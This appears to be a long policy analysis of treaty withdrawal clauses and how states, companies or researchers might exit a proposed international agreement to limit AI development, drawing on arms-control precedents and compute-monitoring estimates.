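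Negotiators can add to these surviving duties. Many investment treaties protect existing investments for ten to twenty years after a party leaves. By contrast, the IAEA's standard inspection agreement with a non-nuclear party to the NPT lasts only as long as the state belongs to the treaty.

### What a withdrawal clause contains

A withdrawal clause may limit the grounds for leaving. According to Helfer, most treaties don't require a state to justify leaving, and a typical notice is a letter of two or three paragraphs giving a date. Arms control treaties are the main exception, because their supreme-interests clauses let a state leave only if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Under Article X of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the departing state itself "decides" whether this has happened, so the other parties can dispute its reasons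 but can't vote on them.

This formula comes from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. American negotiators wanted an exit partly in case China, which had not signed, tested a bomb. China tested one in October 1964, but no country left the treaty.

A state that uses a supreme-interests clause usually has to describe, in its withdrawal notice, the events that it says threaten those interests. The other parties can then respond to its specific concerns and perhaps resolve them. Some treaties also require the state to notify the UN Security Council, which then has until the end of the notice period to act.

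All the treaty's duties continue during the notice period, including any duty to admit inspectors. Article 68 of the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke its notice before it takes effect. Some treaties bar a state from giving notice for a set period after it joins. Many also provide for regular review conferences, where an unhappy party can seek changes before deciding whether to leave.

| Treaty | Duration | Grounds for leaving | Notice | Who is told | Review or renewal |
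|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | To the end of 1936, then until a party gives notice | None needed | Two years | All parties, through the US government | Conference within a year of a notice taking effect |
| NPT (1968) | 25 years at first; indefinite since 1995 | Supreme interests, with a statement of events | Three months | All parties and the Security Council | Conference every five years |
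| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | Supreme interests, with a statement | Six months | The other party | Joint review every five years |
| START I (1991) | 15 years | Supreme interests, with a statement | Six months | The other parties | Extensions of five years |
| New START (2010) | Ten years | Supreme interests, with a statement | Three months | The other party | Extension of up to five years |
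| Paris Agreement (2015) | Unlimited | None needed | One year, after a three-year wait | The UN Secretary-General | Global review every five years |

Finke surveys all six of these treaties but gets two details wrong. The NPT requires three months' notice, not six, and Japan gave notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty less than 13 years after signing it, not 24. Although the negotiators planned for a member that wanted to leave, Finke finds that none of the treaties in the survey set conditions under which the treaty's work would be finished and every party released.

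In the table, the treaties on nuclear weapons have shorter notice periods for withdrawal than the agreement on greenhouse gases. A government that fears for its survival doesn't want to wait a year to leave a treaty, even though a sudden exit could harm its rivals the most.

The Paris Agreement's longer timetable gave Americans time to vote in a presidential election before their country's first withdrawal took effect. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but a three-year wait prevented it from giving notice until November 2019. It left on 4 November 2020, the day after the election, and rejoined under President Biden less than four months later. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, when the three-year wait had already passed, and the United States left a year later.

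### Why governments agree to exits

A simple calculation shows how much a right to leave can matter to a government deciding whether to join. Suppose it sees a 70 per cent chance that a treaty will be worth +4 to it, and a 30 per cent chance that it will be worth −10. If the government can't leave, the expected value is

0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−10) = 2.8 − 3 = −0.2

Staying out is worth zero, so it declines. If it could leave when the treaty turned out badly, and so limit its loss to −2, the expected value would be

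0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × (−2) = 2.8 − 0.6 = +2.2

and it would join. The treaty is no more likely to succeed, but a mistake now costs less. In this example, even a slow and expensive exit would be enough, as long as it kept the loss below about 9.3.

Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. Such a clause can also lead states to accept stricter commitments, and a government that later finds the treaty intolerable can leave openly instead of cheating in secret.

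In *Exit, No Exit*, the political scientists Koremenos and Nau (2010) studied exit clauses in a random sample of 142 agreements from the UN's treaty collection. About 60 per cent had an exit clause, which matches the 86 agreements in which they compared notice periods. Nearly all the human rights agreements had one, but fewer than half of the security agreements did. Most of the agreements were bilateral, so the proportion might differ among large multilateral treaties.

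Helfer summarises their main results in *Flexibility in International Agreements*. Notice periods were longer in agreements with an "enforcement problem", meaning that each party is tempted to cheat while the others comply. Waiting periods before a party could leave were longer where there was a "commitment problem", meaning that a government may later be tempted to abandon a policy it now thinks right. The most common notice periods were twelve and six months. Finke calculates that a four-month period would be at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements, so the NPT's three months is short by general standards. An agreement to limit AI would have a severe enforcement problem, so this pattern suggests that its negotiators would want a long notice period. Arms control negotiators, however, have mostly chosen short ones.

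States can also leave a treaty when it expires. Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found that negotiators are more likely to set a time limit when the future is more uncertain. About two-thirds of the 146 treaties in that sample had a limited duration. Expiry lets states leave without accusing anyone or claiming an emergency, but they also lose the protection of a treaty that may still be working.

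States seldom leave treaties. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals across 5,416 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. Those withdrawals involved only 191 of the agreements (3.5 per cent), an average of about eight each.

### What exit costs the other parties

The calculation above omits the other parties' right to leave. If the government expects some of them to leave, the treaty is worth less to it even when it goes well. If this halves the good outcome from +4 to +2, the expected value falls from +2.2 to +0.8. The government would decline again if the good outcome were worth less than about +0.86.

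The parties also have less reason to make sacrifices that would be hard to reverse. A state that destroys its missiles or closes its data centres will be exposed if a rival leaves the next year. *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* reaches a similar result with an economic model in which states do best to cooperate less from the start if exit is possible.

States can also bargain by threatening to leave. In the 1970s and 1980s the United States withdrew from the International Labour Organization and from UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, and stopped funding both. It rejoined after they had changed in ways it wanted. A small country could not have done the same, and in an AI agreement the threat would be most effective if it came from the United States or China.

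Some evidence suggests that states don't always prefer treaties that are easy to leave. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) used data on 619 environmental agreements, mainly from 2004 to 2014, and found that states were more likely to sign those with relatively long notice periods, although few agreements had them. A long notice period makes it harder for a state to leave, but it also makes it harder for its partners to leave, which may matter more where free-riding is the main worry. Signing an environmental treaty is a smaller risk than giving up a weapon, though, so rival powers may not behave the same way.

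Peacock and colleagues also found that states were more likely to sign a treaty if it had the same type of withdrawal clause as treaties they had signed before. They think this is partly because the same officials advise on many treaties and grow comfortable with certain wording. This familiarity is a practical reason to use the supreme-interests formula in an AI treaty, as the MIRI draft does.

Leaving a treaty may damage a state's relations with the other members. Using data on all treaties registered with the UN, the political scientist Averell Schmidt found that after a withdrawal the other members ratify fewer agreements with the state that left. When France withdrew from the NATO agreement on the status of allied forces in 1966, its allies were angry even though they had known it planned to leave. The prospect of such damage may not stop a government that believes its survival is at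 stake.

### Japan and the limits on battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. According to UK Parliament records, Japan gave notice of termination on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty as early as its terms allowed. Time magazine reported that the whole world had long expected Japan's notice.

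Japan's notice alone ended the treaty for all five countries. Japan walked out of talks on a replacement in January 1936, and the United States, Britain and France signed a weaker treaty without it. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship with nearly twice the displacement the old treaty allowed. Its designers had started work before Japan gave notice. The two-year notice period gave the other navies warning but also gave Japan time to prepare lawfully for the end of the limits.

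Finke suggests that an AI agreement might do without a withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up, and cites the naval treaty's relative success as a reason. But the naval treaty had a withdrawal clause, and the treaty ended because Japan used it.

### North Korea's two notices

North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993 that it would withdraw from the NPT. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *UN Treaty on the Non Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2011), its stated reasons were the American and South Korean military exercise Team Spirit, which it called a nuclear war rehearsal, and the demand for special inspections. The second reason is a problem for any inspection regime, because North Korea was treating the use of the regime's strongest power as an emergency that justified leaving.

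After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on 11 June 1993, a day before it would have taken effect. On 10 January 2003, after the deal that had frozen its reactor collapsed, North Korea announced that it would leave the treaty the next day, saying it had already served all but one day of its notice. Treaty law lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal, but has no rule that lets it pause the notice period for a decade. If the 1993 suspension amounted to a revocation, North Korea had to give the other parties a new three months' notice.

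NPT members never agreed on whether North Korea had left the treaty. At their next meeting, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate so that nobody had to rule on the question. Many states still don't accept the withdrawal, and in 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test, the Security Council told it to retract the withdrawal. By then the legal question made little practical difference. North Korea's first notice period had been useful because it gave diplomats a deadline and North Korea a reason to bargain, but in 2003 there was effectively no notice.

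### Three treaties between Washington and Moscow

The ABM Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles, on the theory that neither side would risk attacking if it could not block retaliation. The United States gave notice on 13 December 2001 and left six months later. President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered protection against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks". No such attack had taken place, but the treaty let each party decide for itself whether extraordinary events had threatened its supreme interests, so a changed view of the threat was enough to justify withdrawal.

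President Putin called the decision a mistake, but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The United States and Russia signed a short treaty on nuclear warheads in May 2002, before the exit took effect. The day after it did, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, an arms reduction treaty that had never entered into force. Workers broke ground for American missile interceptors in Alaska that week. The exit seemed to do the United States little harm at the time, but in 2018 Putin presented a series of new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to American missile defences.

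In 2014 the United States began publicly accusing Russia of violating the INF Treaty by testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal and, citing Russia's breach, immediately suspended its own obligations. Russia then suspended its obligations too. The Pentagon began making parts for new missiles during the notice period, and on 18 August, 16 days after the treaty ended, it tested a missile that the treaty would have banned. The notice period did little to restrain either side, because treaty law lets a state respond to a serious breach without waiting. Russia said it would not be the first to deploy such missiles, but dropped that promise in August 2025.

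In February 2023, Putin announced that Russia, which was already refusing inspections, was suspending its participation in New START. Neither party formally withdrew. Some treaties contain an escape clause, which lets a party set aside certain duties for a time without leaving. These clauses are common in trade treaties, and states used the one in the main postwar trade agreement 150 times between 1950 and 1994. New START had no such clause, and the United States called the suspension legally invalid. Russia said it would keep to the limits on warheads and launchers, but both sides stopped sharing most of their data, so each had to rely more on its own satellites and spies.

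The parties had used New START's only extension in 2021. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year if the United States did too. But the governments had made no formal agreement when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, which ended both the limits and the right to inspect.

### The landmine ban

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. They feared an attack by Russia, which had never joined. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026, after the treaty's six-month notice period. Finland and Lithuania had by then announced plans to manufacture mines. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in. The treaty still has about 160 parties.

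Each of the five states that left the mine ban treaty had to explain its reasons in full, and the threat they described was real. But the treaty was meant to bind states in dangerous times, when armies want mines, and these countries left when such a time seemed close. A multilateral treaty can survive this if few states leave, but an AI agreement could hardly survive the loss of the United States or China.

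Ukraine could not leave in the same way because it was at war. Under Article 20 of the mine treaty, if a state is at war when its notice period ends, its withdrawal doesn't take effect until the war is over. The negotiators wanted to hold states to the ban when they would be most tempted to break it. In July 2025 Ukraine, which had decided that it could no longer comply, announced that it was suspending the treaty instead of withdrawing. Several other parties objected that the treaty does not allow suspension.

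## What would leaving an AI agreement or a shared AI project involve?

Article XV of the MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, and a recommendation by Finke are the two existing sets of terms for leaving an agreement to limit AI. Both let a state leave if extraordinary events threaten it. The terms differ on nearly everything else because Scher and colleagues worry about the state that leaves, while Finke worries about a state that never joined.

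| | MIRI draft | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited, with a review every three years | Five years, with a possible extension of two |
| Grounds for leaving | Extraordinary events that jeopardise supreme interests, as the leaver judges | Extraordinary events |
| Notice | 12 months | 4 months |
| Duties before leaving | Give up or disable large chip clusters and chip-making equipment; help certify that it cannot build dangerous AI | None beyond giving notice |
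| Position afterwards | Open to sabotage or attack if it pursues superintelligence | Free of the limits |
| How the limits end for everyone | The two leading powers agree to lift them | The parties agree on conditions for lifting them, or the term runs out |

### Leaving under Article XV

For twelve months after giving notice, a state would have to help the other members certify that it will be unable to train, improve or deploy dangerous AI once it has left. It would have to send its advanced chip-making equipment and every cluster of more than sixteen H100-equivalents abroad, into custody that the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these requirements go beyond the precedents they found. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice and the Outer Space Treaty requires a year's, but neither requires a departing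 state to give anything up.

The certificate has to cover more than the large clusters. A state could lawfully own a thousand separate groups of sixteen chips, which nobody monitors, and connect them the day after it left. At 40 per cent of full speed, those 16,000 chips would reach the draft's 10^24 FLOP limit in under two days. But the certificate's wording is also too broad, because it requires that the departing state be unable to deploy systems above the agreement's thresholds. DeepSeek-R1 is above them, and anyone can download it and run it on sixteen H100s, so no inspector could honestly sign the certificate. Negotiators would need to narrow the requirement to new training.

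Article XV also works badly for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Both would sit on the Executive Council, which decides by consensus, and a state that has given notice remains a member until the notice period ends. A departing United States could therefore veto every proposed place of custody for its own chips. It would then have to destroy them, and it could argue about that for months. The article doesn't mention compensation either, though the chips in a large data centre cost billions of dollars.

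### Leaving under Finke's proposal

Finke imagines an agreement between China and the NATO countries that caps the computing used for a training run. A country outside the agreement that had been far behind gets enough chips for a run at the cap and starts building a data centre. Members need to be able to leave in time to stay ahead. The fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale data centre is twelve months, but the fastest anyone has built a frontier facility is about four months. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice for leaving.

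On this reasoning, four months is the maximum notice period. A member that gave notice on the day construction began would be free to train about when the outsider's building opened, and a member that noticed the construction a month late would start a month behind. Finke adds that the figure would change if builders got faster, or if monitoring let members see or stop an outsider's purchases.

The scenario is a weak argument for letting members leave individually, though. Every member would face the same outsider, and together they could raise the cap immediately without anyone leaving. A member needs the right to leave on its own only if another member blocks the change.

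Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up, but a government might want to leave for other reasons, such as changing its mind about the danger or suspecting a partner of cheating. Finke also warns that members are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty, especially if they can't switch off one another's chips. That seems a good reason to keep the clause even if no outsider could catch up. The five-year term would limit the harm of not having the clause, since an unhappy government could wait for the term to end.

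### Ending the agreement because it has done its job

A state that leaves early frees itself from limits that the other members still think necessary. If the members have made advanced AI safe enough to build, they can lift the limits for everyone, and nobody has to give up any chips.

Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting the limits. Researchers would need a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), and experts would have to agree that the methods work on superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and a jointly monitored project to build the superintelligence. Finke proposes that a new organisation spend the first five years writing such conditions, which would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. Members could then raise the cap in steps as they met the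 conditions.

The two proposals differ most in what happens if members can't agree on whether to keep the limits. Under the MIRI draft the limits stay, and either leading power can keep them in place indefinitely. Under Finke's proposal they lapse after five or seven years, whether or not anyone has made AI safer. This would have the same effect as every member leaving on the same day with all its chips. Finke recognises that developers who expected no renewal would spend the last months preparing for the limits to end, and that members might need extra rules to prevent this.

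### How quickly a leaver could train a banned model

For a training run, breakout time is the size of the run divided by the speed of the chips. If a state has n chips, each performing s operations a second at full speed, and keeps them busy for a fraction u of the time, a run of C FLOP takes

T = C / (n × s × u).

A large data centre might have 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and use 40 per cent of that capacity. It would then perform 4 × 10^19 operations a second and finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours.

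| Size of run | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (the MIRI draft's limit) | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 8 years | 9.5 months | 29 days |
| 10^27 FLOP (MacAskill's threshold) | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

If a state keeps 100,000 chips, it can finish a run at the limit seven hours after its notice period ends. Whether that period lasts three months or twelve, it provides nearly all of the other states' warning, but it does not make the run itself harder.

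The other states can't use the notice period to catch up, because the limits still bind them. Suppose one state gives notice on 1 January and a second takes a month to decide to do the same. Whether the notice period is three months or twelve, the first state will be free of the limits a month before the second, which is long enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The second state can avoid this only by giving notice almost immediately, and then the agreement collapses at the first departure. Negotiators could instead release every state when one leaves, as the Washington Naval Treaty did. That would be fairer to the states that stayed, but it would end the limits.

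A notice period protects the other members much better if the leaver loses its chips before it ends. The leaver then has to rebuild, which by Finke's figures takes four to twelve months if it can buy new chips and may take far longer if it can't. Scher and colleagues think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild in a world that had scrapped its AI chips and the industry that makes them. A leaver without suppliers would be in a rather similar position, though this is a guess. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open question how long China or North Korea would take to produce a chip as good as an H100.

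Article XV sets no timetable within the twelve months, which is a serious gap because a state could leave the surrender of its chips to the last week and then change its mind. The safest order would be to switch off and seal the large clusters within days of the notice, then ship or destroy them near the end of the twelve months. A government that took back its notice in time could then get its chips back in working order.

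These figures measure the time needed to complete a banned training run, which would not necessarily produce a dangerous system. DeepSeek-R1, for example, exceeded the MIRI limit but did not threaten anyone's survival. A member that left would probably need many runs and much more research to get from today's most advanced models to superintelligence, and nobody knows how long that would take. The other members may find it more useful to estimate how long they have before the departing member overtakes them.

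*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have paused AI development, one six months behind the other. If the lagging country secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need twelve months to catch up, because it has been learning mostly from the leader and there is less to learn as the gap closes. But in the model both countries keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months, so after two years of pause, catching up in secret would take only 5.7 months.

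Gan then asks when the agreement stops being worth its cost. The less time a country has to respond, the more it must spend on monitoring to deter a breakout. After about 19 months in the main example, this cost exceeds what a country gains from the agreement. Halving the price of monitoring extends this to about 32 months. Both fall well within Finke's five-year term. The inputs are illustrative, and many come from the AI Futures Project, so the exact timing matters less than the trend. A notice period that seems long enough at signing will protect the members less each year, unless they also limit how many chips they own.

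### Locks, switches and data centres abroad

Scher and colleagues call the terms in Article XV minimal and describe three ways to make leaving harder. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters that permanently shut the clusters down. Manufacturers could build new chips that stop working unless several parties regularly renew a licence. The members could put important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them.

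Chip licences would have to be short. A state with 100,000 chips and newly renewed one-month licences could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP before the licences lapsed. Even a one-day licence would leave time for three training runs at the MIRI limit. But if chips needed a rival's permission every day, hospitals and banks that rely on AI would depend on that rival too, and a technical fault could be mistaken for an attack.

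Locks on chips can also hurt the side that respects them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements by the lead each would give the first defector. If the chips themselves enforce the rules, a state might secretly learn to defeat the restrictions before breaking away, and its rival would fall behind while trying to free its own chips. An agreement based on verification would probably be more stable, because both sides could resume work at about the same time. This is a good argument against relying on locks alone, although a lock that only the other side can open would be harder to defeat in advance.

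In the Plan A scenario, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, according to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by one of the scenario's authors. If the deal broke down, China could easily overrun the American sites, so the Americans would destroy the chips as they left. The Chinese would do the same in Canada. Both countries would then fall back on "cold storage", a smaller stock of chips that they had agreed on in advance, in proportion to their strength before the deal.

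The plan treats a breakdown as likely. One author estimates a chance of about 50 per cent that a slowdown would break down or seriously decay within ten years. Destroying the chips is attractive because neither side would gain by leaving first, but it wouldn't restore the situation before the deal. The post assumes that about half of the progress made during the deal would come from better algorithms and data, which both sides would remember, so their old chips would be much more useful than before. Canada and Mongolia would also have to agree to host sites that would be the first targets in any crisis.

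### Is it still an exit?

An obvious objection to Article XV is that a state that must give up its chips to leave is hardly free to leave. Scher and colleagues largely accept this, writing that states that leave "forgo the right to AI infrastructure". They believe superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, so no state can have a right to build it, whether or not it has signed. They designed the surrender of chips to make an attack on the leaver less likely, because its neighbours would have less to fear. MIRI likewise presents "orderly withdrawal" as one of the draft's alternatives to military conflict. A leaver would also be no worse off than a country that had never joined, because MIRI expects members to deny chips to all outsiders and to ban imports of outsiders' AI services.

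The reply is consistent, but it persuades only people who already share the paper's assessment of the danger. An exit clause usually exists to protect a state that turns out to have been wrong to join. If the limits prove to be a mistake, Article XV gives that state no relief. It has to persuade the Executive Council to change the agreement, which for most countries means persuading the United States and China.

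Strict terms for lawful departure also make unlawful departure relatively more attractive, unless the other parties can shut the chips down remotely or respond very fast. A government that gave notice would alert its rivals a year in advance and then have to hand over the chips it wanted to keep. If it instead expelled the inspectors one evening and began training, it could use 100,000 chips to finish a run at the limit by morning.

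A gentler version might let a departing country keep enough monitored chips to run existing models, with inspectors staying to check how the chips are used. The country would lose its vote and its say over future limits, but its hospitals could keep using software that relies on those models. The country would still not be fully free, but a finance minister could defend the arrangement to a parliament.

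### Dividing a shared project

A member that leaves a shared project will want its share of what the members have built together. The draft treaty in MacAskill's plan has no exit terms. Its last article, on governance, covers only voting, equity, the location of computing and the ownership of intellectual property. General treaty law would therefore apply to a member that wanted to leave, and it might give that member no right to do so.

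The treaty is meant to be temporary. Members would replace it within five years of developing AGI, or in 2045 if that came first. This follows the original Intelsat, which began under interim agreements in 1964 and got permanent ones in 1973. The American company Comsat started with about 61 per cent of Intelsat, and the permanent agreement capped any one member's votes at 40 per cent. Comsat's partners improved their position by renegotiating, without having to leave. America's partners in the AI treaty might find that harder five years after AGI, when the United States could perhaps manage without them.

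What a departing founder could take depends on the asset, and the most valuable asset is the model itself. In Forethought's design, each of the nine founders holds part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six. A founder that left with its part could not use it alone, and the other eight could still decrypt the model. If three founders left, the remaining six would all have to agree, and if four left, nobody could decrypt it. The project would therefore need to issue new parts and cancel the old ones after each departure.

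Splitting the weights protects stored copies better than working ones, because a data centre has to load the weights onto its chips in usable form to run a model. Half of the project's computing would be in the United States, so if the American government decided to leave, it might not need anyone's permission to keep a model already running there. MacAskill includes the shutdown switches so that the other founders could stop the machines before the host took over.

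He does not explain whether one leader could use a switch alone. If so, a small founder could threaten to halt the whole project as it left, and the others would have to cut off its access as soon as it gave notice. Requiring several leaders to act together would remove that threat but also some of the protection. The switches would also need to work against a host that controls the building, the power supply and the engineers, which would be hard to achieve.

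A host has a strong claim to the chips in practice, whatever the contract says. The other eight founders share the remaining half of the computing, averaging about 6 per cent of the total each. A departing member could keep its buildings and either let the project remove the chips or buy the chips at an agreed price. The Netherlands would have a different kind of leverage, because it could leave with few chips and still refuse to sell the project any more of ASML's machines.

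Equity is the easiest part to settle. The eight smaller founders hold 15 per cent between them, or just under 2 per cent each. The draft lets outsiders buy shares but has no rule for selling them back. Under Intelsat's interim agreement, a member could leave on three months' notice after paying its debts and a negotiated part of the costs of contracts already signed. Under the permanent agreement, Intelsat valued the leaver's share and paid it out. A share in satellites was reasonably simple to value, but a share in an almost finished AGI might be worth nothing or a large part of the world economy. The leaver would have reason to overstate its value, and the remaining members to understate it.

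Under MacAskill's plan, a country that left quietly could apply to be a non-member "in good standing", a status whose benefits include a promise to respect its sovereignty. But deciding who qualifies takes two-thirds of the votes, so the United States, with 52 per cent of the equity, could block an application. A founder that left after a quarrel with Washington therefore couldn't count on getting this status.

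Secrets are the hardest thing to divide when a partner leaves a shared AI project. The project would own the intellectual property, but the former partner would still know how the models work. CERN, the European physics laboratory, publishes its results, so when Spain left in 1969 (it rejoined in 1983), what its physicists knew was not a concern. An AGI project with strict secrecy would be closer to Euratom, the European nuclear community.

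Britain left Euratom in January 2020, nearly three years after giving notice. Euratom formally owned the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civil industries, and it gave up its title to the material in Britain. Britain had to set up its own nuclear inspectors, sign new agreements with the IAEA and replace supply treaties with countries such as the United States and Canada. JET, a European fusion experiment in Oxfordshire, kept running until 2023. This is an encouraging example for AI because inspections never lapsed and a shared machine kept running in the country that left. However, Britain already had nuclear weapons and was leaving for reasons unrelated to them, so its partners did not fear what it would do next.

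### Could a company move abroad?

A company can't withdraw from a treaty, but it might try to evade one. Under the MIRI draft, each state must stop every entity in its jurisdiction from doing prohibited research, and nobody may fund, host, equip or teach such research elsewhere. Scher and colleagues wrote these rules to stop a company in one country from evading the treaty by hiring an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third. All three governments would be responsible for preventing this.

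A company that wanted to move to a non-member country could transfer its registration and money in weeks. It couldn't lawfully take its chips, because moving them requires the technical body's approval. Renting chips located in a member country wouldn't help, since inspectors monitor those chips no matter who uses them. The company would also lose its customers in the coalition if the members banned its services, as MIRI recommends.

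A fleeing firm could easily take its model weights, though. A thousand smuggled chips would need nearly a month to train a new model up to the MIRI limit. But they could give an existing model 10^23 FLOP of further training, the most the draft allows, in about three days, and then keep training it past that limit. A firm that fled with a good model would therefore be much more dangerous than one that had to start again. The draft's rules on chips do little about this, so members would have to keep the companies' own managers from taking the weights of their best models.

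If a state left the agreement, it would have to give up its large clusters, and its AI companies would want to move to a member country to stay in business. The remaining members could encourage this by offering the companies computing power.

In MacAskill's project, a company such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI would do the work under contract. The company could presumably end the contract, but the project would own the models, and member countries would have banned frontier training outside the project without its approval. The draft doesn't cover methods the company developed before signing. A contractor would insist on keeping those, and its partners would have trouble distinguishing them from what the company had learned since.

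### Could researchers resign, speak out or work elsewhere?

Researchers could resign under any of these plans, but it is less clear what they could do next. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 names on papers and announcements for six leading models, and estimated that about 5,000 people do technical work at the top companies. A few hundred of them are probably critical. MIRI argues that if even a few moved to a country outside the agreement, they could disproportionately help its AI programme.

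The restrictions would therefore follow researchers abroad. Besides monitoring their employment, governments would discourage them from visiting hostile countries. Researchers would need to know that they risked arrest if they moved to a non-member to continue forbidden work. MIRI also proposes funding jobs in safer research, partly so that a rogue state would have to pay more to hire anyone. The jobs seem likely to do more good than the threat of arrest, because most researchers would prefer a career to conflict with their government. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives people the right to leave any country, but it allows exceptions for national security, which a government could interpret very broadly.

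Article X of the MIRI draft would strongly protect people who report violations. It voids any non-disclosure or non-disparagement agreement that would prevent a protected report, forbids retaliation, and protects relatives and close associates who help or are at risk. But because it covers people who inform the coalition or a member government, a researcher who went to a newspaper might not qualify. Publishing a banned method to show that the rules were pointless would still violate them.

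These duties have no end date for individuals. If a state withdrew, its researchers would no longer face penalties at home, but they could still face arrest when they travelled to a country that had stayed in the agreement.

The same worry would apply to a shared project on a smaller scale, since its staff would know more than anyone else about an almost finished AGI. MacAskill lists a ban on citizens working for American AI projects among the threats that other countries could use to get the United States to negotiate. A departing member could make the same threat and call its scientists home. The draft treaty has no article on staff, so its negotiators would have to decide whether a Dutch engineer could stay on after the Netherlands had left, and who would guarantee that she could return home.

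## What could be done about a state that cheats, bars inspectors or leaves?

To enforce an AI agreement, the other parties have to find a breach, agree that it is one, and respond before the offender gets what it wanted. If each step had an independent 90 per cent chance of success, all three would succeed about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

The main difficulty with a covert project is detecting it. A government that bars inspectors does so openly, but it will have an excuse, as Iran did after the bombing, and the other parties have to decide whether to accept it. A state that leaves on the agreed terms hasn't breached the agreement, so its former partners have fewer lawful ways to stop what it does next.

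### How many chips could stay hidden?

The best-known estimate, from *Introducing Plan A*, is that the United States and China could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Hamamoto (2026) points out in *What Is AI 2040* that the scenario itself differs slightly, with each government confident by the end of the first year that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent.

The two governments trace the chips mostly by comparing records. Companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth about $100 million, declare them, and chip factories and other suppliers declare what they sold. Analysts from many countries compare the lists, and each side's inspectors visit the other's data centres. The threshold for declaring chips then falls to 0.001 per cent of the world's computing, or about 2,800 H100-equivalents. About 1 per cent of sales still can't be traced, mostly because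 smugglers kept no record of their customers or because owners had retired the chips. Satellite images reveal data centres holding half of the untraced chips, and both governments offer money and an amnesty to anyone who comes forward with the rest.

These events are fictional, but they are based on a model in which a competent Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert an estimated 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's computing without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence. The story's hidden 1.5 per cent is therefore close to the pessimistic end of the range. The main assumptions are that sellers' records are nearly complete and that nobody starts preparing much earlier.

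The smuggling of American chips into China is the closest we have to a real test. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock, twice what Plan A would leave hidden. Public allegations account for fewer than 300,000. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of all diversion becomes public, but the true share could be between 10 and 80 per cent.

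Comparing records can reveal discrepancies. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 chips didn't prove that anyone had broken the law.

In one respect this test is unfair to Plan A, because nobody had a right to inspect data centres in China. Selling smuggled chips is legal there, and many buyers probably use them openly. Under an agreement, the Chinese government would have to account for these chips, but inspectors matter most if it has decided not to account for them.

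A small percentage of chips can also be enough for a large project. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that national totals matter less than whether a country can concentrate enough chips in one laboratory. The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are comparable to what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time.

Inspectors can ignore ordinary electronics. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, training one frontier model on such devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and personal computers, and no government could secretly use that many.

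### Would the hidden chips take a decade to matter?

In the scenario's account of a covert Chinese project, China hides about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and developers use roughly half of them for research. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why such a project would need until about 2044 to build superintelligence, when developers in the scenario's unrestrained race build it in 2031, only a year after the pause would have begun. One of the scenario's authors replied that research depends on computing power and the project would have very little.

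Cotra's simple model supports that answer. In it, if the researchers' labour stays the same, the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of the computing available for experiments. A project with 1/200 of the chips would therefore take about 14 years to do a year's work (√200 ≈ 14).

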